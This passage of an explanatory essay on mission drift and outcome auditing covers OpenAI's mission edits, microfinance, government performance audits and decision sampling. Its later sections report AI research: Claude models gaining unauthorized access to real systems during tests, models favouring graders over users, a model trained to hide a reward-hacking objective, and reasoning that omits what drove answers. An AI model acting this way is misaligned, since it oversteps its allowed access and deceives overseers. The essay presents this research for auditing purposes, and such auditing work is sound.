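| 2024 | Cuts the statement to one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

Gioino's (2026) news article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, prints six versions, which makes five changes. It also says "safely" appeared in every tax return before the 2024 one, although OpenAI added that word only in 2022. The earlier versions did mention "safe AI technology", so the 2024 statement is the first without any reference to safety, and also the first without the phrase about financial return.

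The main critic is Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, he notes that the new wording coincided with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the return in November 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring. The investors who supplied the $6.6 billion had required that their money become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company. Ebrahim argues that the edits are a sign that profit now ranks above safety. He also thinks it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the business accountable for safety if neither has it in its mission.

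In a December 2024 article about its structure, OpenAI (2024) said that it had rephrased its mission in 2019 and that the words had "changed to serve the same goal". The article came out eleven months before OpenAI filed the shortened statement, so it can't be a reply to Ebrahim. The dates partly support OpenAI's account, because OpenAI (2019) used nearly the same sentence as the 2024 return when it announced its for-profit arm. But the return omits the words that came next in 2019, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work).

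OpenAI still commits to safety elsewhere. Its charter promises an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and even the 2024 return describes AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work. Under the restructuring agreement, a safety committee can take steps that may include halting a release, and the business's board must consider only the mission when it decides on safety and security. Ebrahim and the company therefore disagree about what the mission implies. The missing word changes little if AI has to be safe in order to benefit all of humanity, but it may change a good deal if directors can weigh safety against other benefits, because the mission statement they consult doesn't mention safety.

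If Ebrahim is right, OpenAI's leaders chose a new purpose and put it on a public form, which would be an openly decided change rather than drift. The company's position is that only the wording changed. The tax returns fit both readings equally well. Choosing between them would require looking at decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted.

The edits are also a poor guide to when OpenAI changed. In 2019, OpenAI made its most important change of structure until then by setting up a for-profit arm, which it intended to make "significant profits" to repay its investors. Yet the mission statement on its form for that year was the same as for 2018, and the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return stayed on the form through 2023.

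Comparing records with the latest mission statement is also a weak test because the organization can rewrite the statement. Almost any useful AI product could be said to benefit humanity, so a reader who compares OpenAI's 2024 work with its 2024 mission will struggle to find a conflict. The 2016 version is a stricter standard because in it OpenAI hoped to share its plans and capabilities openly. Its 2020 return describes offering GPT-3 to selected developers in a private trial. There may have been good reasons for that, but the reader can see the change and ask about it.

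It is sensible to compare an organization's records with its stated purpose at the time funders gave their money. OpenAI raised about $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit, and those donors gave to the organization as it then described itself. Willison's work shows that old tax returns make this comparison possible for an American charity. A private contractor such as the placement firm has no duty to publish its mission, so the city would have to keep its own record of what it had wanted.

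### Average loan size in microfinance

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to poor people whom ordinary banks won't serve. Many are expected to cover their costs, and critics have long worried that this pushes them towards better-off customers. Poorer people generally borrow less, so researchers often use a lender's average loan value per borrower as a sign of whom it serves. If the average rises, the lender may be shifting away from poorer customers.

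The incentive is easy to see in a simplified version of the model in Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*. Leaving out deposits and the risk that borrowers won't repay:

average loan = (profit per borrower + cost per borrower) ÷ interest margin

The interest margin is the difference between the rate a lender charges and the rate it pays to borrow. Suppose the margin is 20% and each borrower costs $50 a year to serve. A lender that wants $10 of profit per borrower needs an average loan of $300. If it wants $20, it needs an average loan of $350, which gives it a reason to look for richer customers. But if it also cuts its costs to $40 per borrower, it can go back to $300. So pressure for profit doesn't have to cause drift if the lender is also becoming more efficient.

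Mersland and Strøm looked for mission drift in 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008. Rating agencies had collected the data, which the researchers considered more reliable than lenders' own reports. After adjusting for local prices, the average loan was under $750 and the median was $332. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, even though income per person in developing countries almost doubled between 1998 and 2008. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending and rural lending, which tend to reach poorer people, became more common, although fewer lenders reported a preference for lending to women. Mersland and Strøm found no evidence of mission drift in the industry as a whole.

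The data did support their model, however. Loans were larger where profit per borrower was higher (a standardized effect of about 0.54) and where costs were higher (about 0.85). An individual lender could therefore drift if it sought more profit without becoming more efficient. The industry average can stay steady while some lenders move to richer customers and others move to poorer ones.

Loan size can mislead in both directions. In *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?*, CGAP, an organization that studies financial services for poor people, accepts loan size as only a very rough guide to poverty and warns against treating a rise as proof of drift. It explains that a borrower's first loans mostly reflect the lender's caution. If a lender starts everyone at $100 and offers $50 more each year to those who repay, and the same borrowers all stay, its average loan will double by the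 third year even though it has taken on no richer customers.

Rapid growth has the opposite effect. The number of borrowers in Mersland and Strøm's sample grew by about 44% a year, and at a lender growing that fast, at least three in ten borrowers at the end of the year are new. Their small first loans hold down the average loan size, which could stay flat even while the lender recruited better-off people. This weakens the reassuring result but doesn't overturn it, because the changes in rural and group lending also support it.

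Mersland and Strøm acknowledge the problems with averages and suggest two alternatives. One is the average loan to new customers only, which a lender could calculate from its own files and which would remove much of the distortion from repeat borrowing. The other is the percentage of borrowers below a poverty line, and for that someone has to find out how poor the borrowers are. (Whether the loans improve borrowers' lives is another question again.)

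### Adaptation that looks like drift

A reader with perfect figures on programmes and customers could still mistake an improvement for drift. Farah Kodeih, Henri Schildt and colleagues studied such a change at a Finnish nonprofit, which they followed for five years from its founding during the European refugee crisis. Their study appeared in Organization Science in 2025, and IESEG's *Nonprofits* summarizes the findings. The founders wanted to integrate refugees through technology entrepreneurship, a vision that attracted donors and volunteers. But the volunteers who worked with refugees found that most of them did not want to start a company and needed practical help finding work. After some conflict, the volunteers steered the organization towards providing that help.

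A donor who compared the nonprofit's activities with its founding vision would have seen start-up training give way to help with finding jobs, and might well have called it programmatic drift. Whether that was right depends on how broadly one reads the purpose. The organization had left its purpose if that was to create refugee entrepreneurs, but if it was to integrate refugees into Finnish society, the volunteers probably served it better than the founders' plan did. In Schildt's view, leaders guard against mission drift while front-line workers guard against irrelevance.

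Tremblay-Boire uses the term "mission adaptation" for such cases. It covers changing programmes to suit new circumstances and temporarily building up administration to serve the mission better later. Falk's *Mission in Motion* (2026) treats drift as a matter of how an organization's representatives interpret its mission, not of particular activities or resources. It draws on a case study of Sweden's largest nonprofit, a former state church that also provides welfare. This view is a useful warning against reading too much into a spending table. But if the representatives' interpretation were the only standard, an organization could stop counting as adrift by persuading its staff that nothing had changed. Donors and the people the organization serves also need some say in what its mission means.

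Legitimate adaptation also weakens the evidence from the placement firm's lists. The earlier calculation assumed that 15% of contractors that had not drifted would show a sharp move towards warehouses. The real figure could be higher if shipyards have closed in many cities or jobseekers want seasonal work that fits around childcare. If it is 45%, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the chance of drift rises to 33% instead of 60%. That is still a good reason for the council to ask questions, and a clean audit would not have given it one.

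At both the Finnish nonprofit and the placement firm, the people who dealt directly with jobseekers moved the work away from the original plan, one case at a time. The volunteers were responding to what refugees said they needed, while the agents were responding to the payments. A reader could have full, honest accounts of both changes and still not know which organization was serving people better. To find out, the reader would have to ask the refugees and the jobseekers what had happened to them.

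## Auditing outcomes instead of reports

Some auditors already audit outcomes, mostly for governments. In a performance audit, they examine whether a programme works and is worth its cost, rather than whether its accounts are correct. The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), an association of national audit offices, states in its *Performance Audit Principles* (2019) that performance auditing focuses on "activity and results rather than reports or accounts."

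An outcome audit is narrower than a performance audit. It independently checks whether an organization is achieving its purpose, using evidence the organization does not control. An auditor who studies whether a hospital overpaid for its scanners is doing a performance audit but not an outcome audit, because the price of a scanner does not measure patients' health.

Auditors defend this work by arguing that the people who pay for a programme often have no other way to learn whether it does any good. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Federal Programs* (2026) reports that GAO regularly finds programmes unable to tell whether they are "solving the problem they were created to fix." Agencies tend to track the money they have to spend and their outputs, such as the number of people who received benefits, but often lack figures on outcomes.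 In GAO's 2020 survey of federal managers, only about a third of respondents had access to thorough evaluations of their programmes.

The city in the job-placement example is in the same position, because it has no figure for lasting employment.

Some programmes are measured better. GAO identified 15 federal programmes that serve only pregnant women, young children and their families, and 12 of them set goals, collected data and used it to check progress. Such a programme can still get poor results, but its managers will know about them.

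### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

INTOSAI's principles define three standards for judging a programme. Economy means keeping the cost of resources down while getting them on time and in the right quantity and quality. Efficiency means getting the most output from those resources. Effectiveness means meeting the programme's objectives and achieving the intended results.

A drifting organization can improve on the first two while failing the third. In the earlier variant of the placement firm example, where gross margin rises and overheads fall, the cost per placement drops from $3,600 to $3,000 in year 3. An auditor who looked only at efficiency would see more placements at a lower cost and might recommend the firm to other cities. But the firm saved that money by shifting to quick placements, which left few people in lasting work.

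The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026), a practical guide for national audit offices, therefore advises against examining any one of the three in total isolation. Auditors who consider economy without outcomes may favour cheap programmes that don't work. The reverse mistake is to praise a programme for its results without asking whether they were very costly.

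The handbook divides effectiveness into how far the programme met its objectives and whether it caused the result. One of its examples is the UK National Audit Office's 2019 review of Help to Buy, a scheme of government loans to home buyers. The auditors examined whether the scheme had encouraged buyers who would not otherwise have entered the market. Loans to people who would have bought a home anyway raise the number of loans without adding to the scheme's effect.

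Effectiveness also depends on whose objectives the auditor uses. If the auditor used a placement target set by the firm's own managers, the firm would pass. INTOSAI tells auditors to discuss their criteria (the standards they judge a programme against) with the audited organization, but makes the auditor responsible for the final choice. The auditor could choose lasting work as the criterion, since the council voted for that.

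INTOSAI also tells performance auditors not to question a legislature's intentions, but they can report that the rules, or how officials carried them out, prevented the programme from achieving its objectives. So while the firm's financial auditor has to take the contract as given, a performance auditor could tell the council that its contract is part of the problem.

American government auditors follow similar standards, known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. Its possible aims for an audit of effectiveness include determining whether a programme produced results inconsistent with its objectives and assessing whether its performance measures are relevant. Both aims fit the placement firm closely. Contracts often require the Yellow Book, and auditors can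 also use it voluntarily for work on private contractors, so the city could write it into its agreement with the firm.

INTOSAI does not normally expect a performance audit to give an overall opinion comparable to the one on financial statements, so a reader has to check which questions the auditor asked. Auditors have wide discretion in choosing those questions. An auditor who spent a year on the placement firm's purchasing might find nothing wrong, and the council would learn nothing about whether the jobs lasted.

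### Western Australia, New Zealand and Australia

An audit office can carry out only a limited number of performance audits each year. Western Australia's audit office presented 24 reports to parliament in 2024–25, including its regular summaries of financial audits. A small agency could go many years without a performance audit. Western Australia, New Zealand and the Australian federal government therefore also have auditors routinely examine the performance information that public bodies publish about themselves.

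Western Australia's version tests most directly whether a body is measuring the right thing. According to the Office of the Auditor General for Western Australia's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), auditors give each state government body an annual opinion on its key performance indicators as well as its financial statements and controls. (Local governments get an opinion only on their financial statements.) The indicators cover effectiveness and efficiency, and the Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) has separate notes on each.

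The organization's leaders certify its performance indicators before the state's auditors give their own opinion, which also covers the indicators' relevance. In the Western Australian Museum's *Certification of Key Performance Indicators* (2014), two board members certified that the indicators came from proper records, fairly represented the museum's performance and were "relevant and appropriate" for assessing it.

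A misstatement test has no equivalent of that last requirement. If the placement firm were a Western Australian agency responsible for getting people lasting work and published only its number of placements, the auditor could object to the indicator even though the number was right. The auditor would record the objection in a qualified opinion, meaning one with a stated exception.

The Western Australian Auditor General (2016) reported that several agencies were still struggling to keep their indicators relevant to their current mandate and operations. Seven agencies received qualified opinions that year, but that total covers financial statements and controls as well as indicators, so it is a poor measure of how often auditors reject an indicator as irrelevant.

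A clean opinion on indicators doesn't mean the results are good. If the placement firm had published its 25% employment rate for year 3 next to the 60% for year 1, the auditor could have called the indicator relevant and fair. The council would still have had to notice the fall and act on it, but it would have had the right number.

New Zealand's scheme puts more weight on the whole report. Under the Office of the Auditor-General's *AG-4*, auditors give an opinion on a public body's performance report when an audit is required or the body chooses to have one. The body normally prepares this report together with its financial statements, and the two should give a coherent picture of its performance and position. Under the standard's full text, *The Audit of Performance Reports* (Office of the Auditor-General, 2023), auditors also assess the forecast performance report, which sets out the body's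 intended performance. That could help catch drift. If the placement firm had forecast in year 1 how many people would still be working after twelve months, the absence of that figure from later reports would have been easier to notice.

Australia's federal Auditor-General Act 1997 (Australian Government, 2018) provides separately for three kinds of audit. Audits of annual performance statements check a public body's own account of how well it achieved its purposes during the year. Audits of performance measures check whether the body's measures are suitable, and performance audits examine the performance itself.

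The Western Australian test would probably be the most useful of the three for the placement firm, because the main fault in the firm's reporting is that it accurately counts the wrong thing. The New Zealand and federal Australian schemes would help most if the firm had once promised the right thing and then stopped mentioning it.

### Checking an indicator or measuring the outcome

In all three schemes, the public body takes the measurements and the auditor examines what it reports. This falls short of an outcome audit even when the indicator is good.

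Suppose the city amends its contract so that the firm must publish the share of people still employed after twelve months. The agents telephone everyone in the year 3 group. They reach 400 of the 500 people who are working, but only 400 of the 1,500 who are not, because many people in the second group have moved or changed their numbers. The firm accurately reports that 50% of the 800 people it reached were employed, but the share for the whole group is 25%.

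A competent auditor would notice that 1,200 people were missing and might well qualify the opinion. The auditor would know that the 50% was unreliable but not what the right figure was. To find the right figure, someone would have to trace the missing people, or a sample of them, by other means.

GAO distinguishes several kinds of evaluation that go beyond an organization's own performance data. In a process evaluation, the evaluator checks whether staff are running a programme as intended. In an outcome evaluation, the evaluator checks whether outcomes have changed in line with the programme's goals. In an impact evaluation, the evaluator compares the results with what would have happened without the programme.

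Two examples from GAO's *Performance Audit Discussion* (2021) show why the last step matters. In one, auditors compare the reading levels of children in an after-school programme with their levels before they joined. Children usually read better as they get older, so some of the improvement would have happened without the programme. The other example compares people who received vouchers with people in similar circumstances who did not. If both groups lived through the same year and economy, the difference between them is better evidence of what the vouchers did.

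The INTOSAI Development Initiative accepts that auditors often cannot make such comparisons. Suitable comparison data may not exist, and separating a programme's effect from everything else that happened can be extremely difficult. The handbook suggests less ambitious alternatives, such as checking whether a programme reached the people it was for.

### What to check at an AI-run firm

Auditors developed these methods for government programmes run by people, but the methods depend little on who makes the decisions. Two practical difficulties with an AI-run firm are that its agents may be able to change how they work across the whole firm in a day, and that its records may be so complete that an auditor is tempted to rely on nothing else. An outcome audit of the placement firm would have to cover the following points.

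1. The auditor needs a dated statement of purpose that the firm cannot edit. In an AI-run firm, the purpose may exist mainly as written instructions to the agents, which the firm may be able to rewrite. The auditor should therefore get the council's original resolution from the city, along with any later vote to accept short jobs.

2. Results for the people served should come from data the firm does not hold. Payroll records at the tax office, if the law allows their use, would show who was still employed after twelve months. They might miss some people, such as the self-employed, so the auditor may also need to contact a sample directly. The auditor should draw that sample from the city's record of payments, since the firm has no way to remove anyone from it.

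3. Someone has to look at the people the firm turned away. Suppose it accepted 1,000 of 1,050 applicants in year 1, but only 2,000 of 3,000 in year 3, and that most of the 1,000 it rejected in year 3 had been out of work for years. The firm would have abandoned the people who most needed help, and the employment rate of those it accepted might rise as a result. In GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, an online chapter of the Yellow Book, one possible audit aim is to determine whether services are accessible to the people who have a right to them.

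4. A comparison group is necessary to estimate what the firm itself achieved. This means similar people whom the firm did not serve, followed over the same twelve months. If more people apply than the firm can take, the city could allocate places by lottery and follow those who missed out. That would be a randomized trial, one of the most rigorous methods in the INTOSAI Development Initiative's handbook.

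5. The auditor should look for harm to outsiders. An employer who takes someone from the firm may have been about to hire another unemployed resident. A warehouse with a steady supply of new workers might also stop offering permanent contracts to its existing staff. None of these people are the firm's clients, so they would not appear in its files or in a survey of the people it placed.

6. The auditor should find out what work the firm has quietly stopped. Reports list what an organization did, and a reader can easily overlook something that is no longer there. The auditor could take the firm's activities in year 1, including calls to the shipyard and to people who had recently started work, and check whether each still happens. The shipyard's hiring manager may remember when the calls ended.

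Some of these checks need only a few telephone calls, while a good comparison group can take a year to follow. A city with little money could start by checking the firm's dated statement of purpose, the people it turned away and the work it discontinued. These checks would give the city a fair idea of whether the firm had changed, but not of how many lasting jobs it had created.

### How many lasting jobs the firm added

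To estimate the results for year 3, an auditor doesn't have to trace all 2,000 people. Suppose the auditor picks 200 of them at random from the city's payment records and finds that 50 were still employed twelve months after they started. That is 25%. The usual formula for the margin of error at the 95% level is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share employed and n is the sample size. With p at 0.25 and n at 200, the margin is 6 percentage points, so the range is about 19% to 31%. For the whole group, that is 380 to 620 people with lasting work. Even the top of the range is about half of the 60% the firm achieved in year 1.

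Some of these people would have found lasting work without the firm. Suppose the auditor follows similar unemployed people whom the firm did not serve, and 25% of them have lasting work over the same period in both years.

| | Year 1 group | Year 3 group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People placed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Still employed after twelve months | 60% | 25% |
| Similar unserved people in lasting work | 25% | 25% |
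| Difference | 35 points | 0 points |
| Lasting jobs the firm added | 350 | 0 |
| City's payment per added job | about $11,400 | none added |

The firm added 350 lasting jobs in year 1 and none in year 3. Without a comparison group, the council would have seen that the programme had got worse, but not that it had stopped adding lasting jobs altogether.

The estimate for year 3 is less certain than the zero in the table suggests, because it combines the sampling error of two groups. With 200 people in each, the margin on the difference is about 8.5 points:

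1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.085

Among 2,000 people, 8.5 points is 170 jobs, so the firm might have added as many as 170 lasting jobs in year 3 or left people with as many as 170 fewer than they would have had without it. The loss could happen if seasonal work kept people from looking for something permanent. In the best case, the city paid about $47,000 for each added job. If the auditor had also sampled 200 people in each group for year 1, the range would be roughly 260 to 440 jobs, well above the range for year 3. The decline is clear even though neither figure is exact.

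Halving the margin of error would require four times as many people, or 800 in each group. Reaching that many by telephone would be expensive, but using payroll records might add little to the cost.

People the auditor can't find are often a bigger problem than sampling error. Suppose the auditor reaches only 160 of the 200 people in the year 3 sample, and 50 of those 160 are working. The employment rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the missing 40 has a job, to 45%, if all of them do. A larger sample with the same proportion missing would leave the same 20-point range.

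The comparison group also has to be similar to the firm's clients. If the auditor used the people the firm had turned away, and the firm had rejected the hardest cases, perhaps only 15% of them would have found lasting work. The firm would then appear to have added 200 jobs in year 3 (10% of 2,000) just by choosing easier clients. A lottery for places avoids this, provided the city runs it rather than the firm.

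A good comparison group also lets the auditor account for changes in the economy. If a recession had cut the share of unserved people in lasting work to 10% in year 3, the firm's 25% would mean it had added 300 lasting jobs. Each would have cost the city about $26,700, more than twice as much as in year 1, but the firm would have been doing something useful in a bad year. The firm's own figures would have shown the same fall from 60% to 25% with or without a recession.

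Twelve months is a debatable cutoff, but hospitals and microcredit lenders face much harder disputes about what to measure.

Even an accurate estimate of zero does not prove that the firm has drifted, because incompetence could produce the same result. Suppose a result this poor appears at 80% of contractors that have drifted and 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if the chance of drift was 20% before the audit, it is now 50%. The city might reasonably decline to renew the contract either way. But to repair the programme, it would need to know whether the agents were trying and failing to find lasting jobs or had stopped trying.

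### Cost and delay

An outcome audit costs more than a check of the accounts and takes longer. Performance audits by Western Australia's audit office took an average of 11.8 months in 2024–25 and cost about A$355,000 each, roughly twice what the office spent on each financial audit opinion for state bodies. Not all of them were outcome audits, and an audit that follows a comparison group for a year could cost more.

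The wait is probably the greater drawback. Twelve-month results for the placement firm's year 3 group are not complete until the end of year 4. If the audit then takes a year, the council gets its answer at the end of year 5. By then it will have paid the firm another $16 million for years 4 and 5, at $8.0 million a year.

When a full comparison isn't practical, the INTOSAI Development Initiative suggests a quicker method, which is to test the programme's theory. The auditor sets out the steps by which the programme is supposed to work and checks whether the early ones are happening. For the placement firm, one early step is finding people jobs that can last a year. An auditor who read the contracts that warehouses offered to 1,400 people in year 3 might find that most of the contracts ended in January. The council could learn this before the year was over.

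Early checks like this matter even more where the purpose is to prevent something rare. The US Department of Homeland Security's Securing the Cities programme helps state and local governments detect and deter nuclear terrorism. In 2019, GAO found that the department was not collecting the information it needed to assess the programme's performance. By 2024, the programme had goals, performance measures and milestones. Its measures have to assess readiness, because a year without an attack is likely whether or not the programme works, and an attack would reveal a failure too late.

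## Examining how decisions are made

Because outcome audits take so long, some people who oversee organizations prefer to examine decisions, which reveal an operating goal most directly. A city that read the placement firm's decisions in the spring of year 3 could rewrite the contract before paying for most of that year's placements.

The argument is stronger still where the purpose is to prevent rare disasters.

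### What 24 safe flights prove

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke apart and all seven people aboard died.

Suppose every flight had the same chance p of killing its crew, whatever had happened on earlier flights. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which such a good record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

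(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The shuttle's record before Challenger was compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 12% per flight.

The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident did little to settle an argument inside NASA about the risk of losing a shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers put the chance of a loss at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers', so the record favoured the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3.

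It would have taken about 300 safe flights in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the loss rate was below 1 in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 missions in total. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which can't be guaranteed in a drifting programme. If managers accept a little more danger each year, the early flights are evidence about the programme when it was safer than it is now.

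Decisions are much more common than disasters, since managers have to choose before every launch which known faults to accept. Counting decisions is useful only if bad ones raise the risk of disaster, and an auditor has to defend that link on engineering grounds.

### Sampling decisions

An auditor can't infer an organization's goal from most of its decisions, because the option that serves the purpose also raises the number. If the only vacancy for a cook is permanent and starts on Monday, the agents will send the cook there whichever goal they are pursuing. The auditor needs cases where the purpose and the number conflict, such as the welder's choice between the warehouse and the shipyard.

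Suppose the auditor draws 100 such cases at random from each year's files, removes the dates, and gives them to two readers who judge separately which consideration won. The lasting job won in 80 of the year 1 cases and 30 of the year 3 cases. That is a drop of 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.12

The readers will disagree about some files, and the auditor should publish how often. Only disagreement about a great many files would cast doubt on a drop this large.

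The sample also helps distinguish drift from incompetence, because an incompetent firm would still choose permanent posts. Suppose that, among firms with results as poor as those in the outcome audit, a drop like this appears at 80% of those that have drifted and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises the probability of drift from 50% after the outcome audit to about 89%.

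An auditor who considers only the options listed in the files can still go wrong. By year 3 the agents have stopped calling the shipyard, so a welder's file may list three warehouses and show no conflict. The auditor would have to use outside sources to find out what other options the welder had, perhaps by checking the permanent vacancies that local employers advertised that week. If 85 of 100 jobseekers could have applied for a permanent post and the agents recorded one for only 40, the other 45 files are strong evidence of drift, even though each looks in order.

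### Dissent and the review of Boeing's safety culture

Employees often know which consideration decided the outcome, even if no one has reviewed a sample of decisions. Under a policy of protected dissent, they can object to a decision on the record, to someone who doesn't control their pay, and managers can't punish them for it. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia wanted technical authority at NASA to be similarly independent of launch schedules.

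In a safety-culture review, outsiders check whether people in an organization report problems and whether anyone acts on them. Congress ordered one at Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes. An expert panel, with members from NASA, unions, airlines and elsewhere in the industry, delivered its report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in February 2024. The members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six company sites. They paid particular attention to the Boeing staff who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, because a manager who wants an aircraft approved quickly has a reason to pressure them.

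The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures for managing safety were complex and kept changing, and many employees could not explain them or their own role in them. Boeing had reorganized the unit that does certification work, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Some interviewees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them.

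The company's documents described safety as its foundation. The panel learned more by comparing those descriptions with what employees knew and feared. But it did not sample engineering decisions to count how often schedule or cost had taken priority over safety, so its findings cover the conditions for good decisions, not the decisions themselves. Fear of retaliation may also have made some employees guarded in interviews.

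Congress ordered the review only after 346 people had died in the crashes. In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, part of the fuselage blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel did not investigate that accident, but it wrote that quality problems emerging during its review had added to its concerns.

### Reading the logs of AI agents

An AI-run firm may have few employees to interview, but its agents can leave much fuller records than a human manager does. The logs may include every message and search, and often the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts.

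Reading large numbers of logs is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that the company discovered while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

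Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agents it checks.

Anthropic had to search almost everything because it was looking for a handful of dramatic events. Measuring drift takes far less reading. If a firm favors quick jobs in 70% of conflicts, a random sample of 200 conflicts will measure that share to within about 6 percentage points, whether the firm has logged thousands of decisions or hundreds of millions. But a search for violations would flag none of the transcripts, because no single one will look wrong.

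### Staging a conflict between the target and the purpose

An auditor can create revealing cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, explains that it tests models in simulated high-stakes situations because these tests are likely to expose behaviour that ordinary testing with real users might miss. Anthropic also warned that no single research team can explore all the possible scenarios.

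At the placement firm, the auditor could write files for 200 invented jobseekers, each with a choice between a quick job and a lasting one, and give every file to the agents twice, changing only the payment rule. In the first version, the firm earns its fee on placement. In the second, it earns the fee only if the person is still employed after twelve months. If the agents choose the lasting job 30% of the time in the first version and 85% in the second, the payment rule determines the choice in most cases, whatever reasons the agents record.

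Mystery shoppers test human staff in a similar way, but a job adviser who sees the same welder twice will remember the first visit. An auditor can run an AI agent from the same starting point hundreds of times.

Researchers have already found a conflict of this kind in AI training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, much as placements stand in for lasting work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarizes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences as training went on, even over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. The researchers claim only that this can happen, but it closely resembles drift because the change was gradual and came from rewarding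 a measure.

### Testing a model for unintended objectives

The most ambitious audits look for the objective inside the model. To test whether this is possible, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a known fault and asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

The fault concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing about 50 invented quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on the documents, then trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to conceal this objective when questioned. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, not just a list of habits.

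Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and used a technique that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

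Four teams are a very small sample, and they differed in skill as well as access. Still, the result suggests that a city's contract should let auditors do more than send the placement agents test cases, since an auditor limited to that is in the same position as the team that failed.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a later attempt to automate the search. An AI agent that investigated the same model found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. An automated auditor that usually fails can still be useful if it is easy to run many times, but a clean result from it is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

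Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a broader test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery and opposition to AI regulation. An auditing agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. Marks and colleagues relied heavily on documents, so their teams may have had one of the easier cases. Some tools produced good evidence when used alone but did little to help the agent reach the right answer.

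Evaluators examine commercial models as well. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. Apollo compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with its own earlier pre-release versions. Such comparisons are well suited to detecting drift because they can show when a tendency began.

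But the placement firm's agents could pass all of these tests. Their model might have no hidden objective and just do what its instructions and the payment rule encourage. An auditor therefore has to test both the underlying model and the agents as the firm runs them, with the same instructions, stored notes and payments.

### Reasons that did not decide the matter

People and models don't always record their real reasons, which makes their decisions much harder to examine. A human adviser who writes "client wanted to start soon" may sincerely believe that was the reason, even if the fee was the deciding factor.

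A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. Both models are now old, and a harmless hint is very different from a hidden goal. But an auditor relying on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

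The omission needn't be deliberate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised the possibility that a model could do some misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without this being obvious to a reader.

Staged choices are a partial answer, because the auditor can change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. If the agents keep writing that clients want to start soon, the auditor can submit clients who say they would rather wait. If those clients are also sent to the warehouse, the agents were not basing the decision on when clients wanted to start.

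### Models that recognize a test

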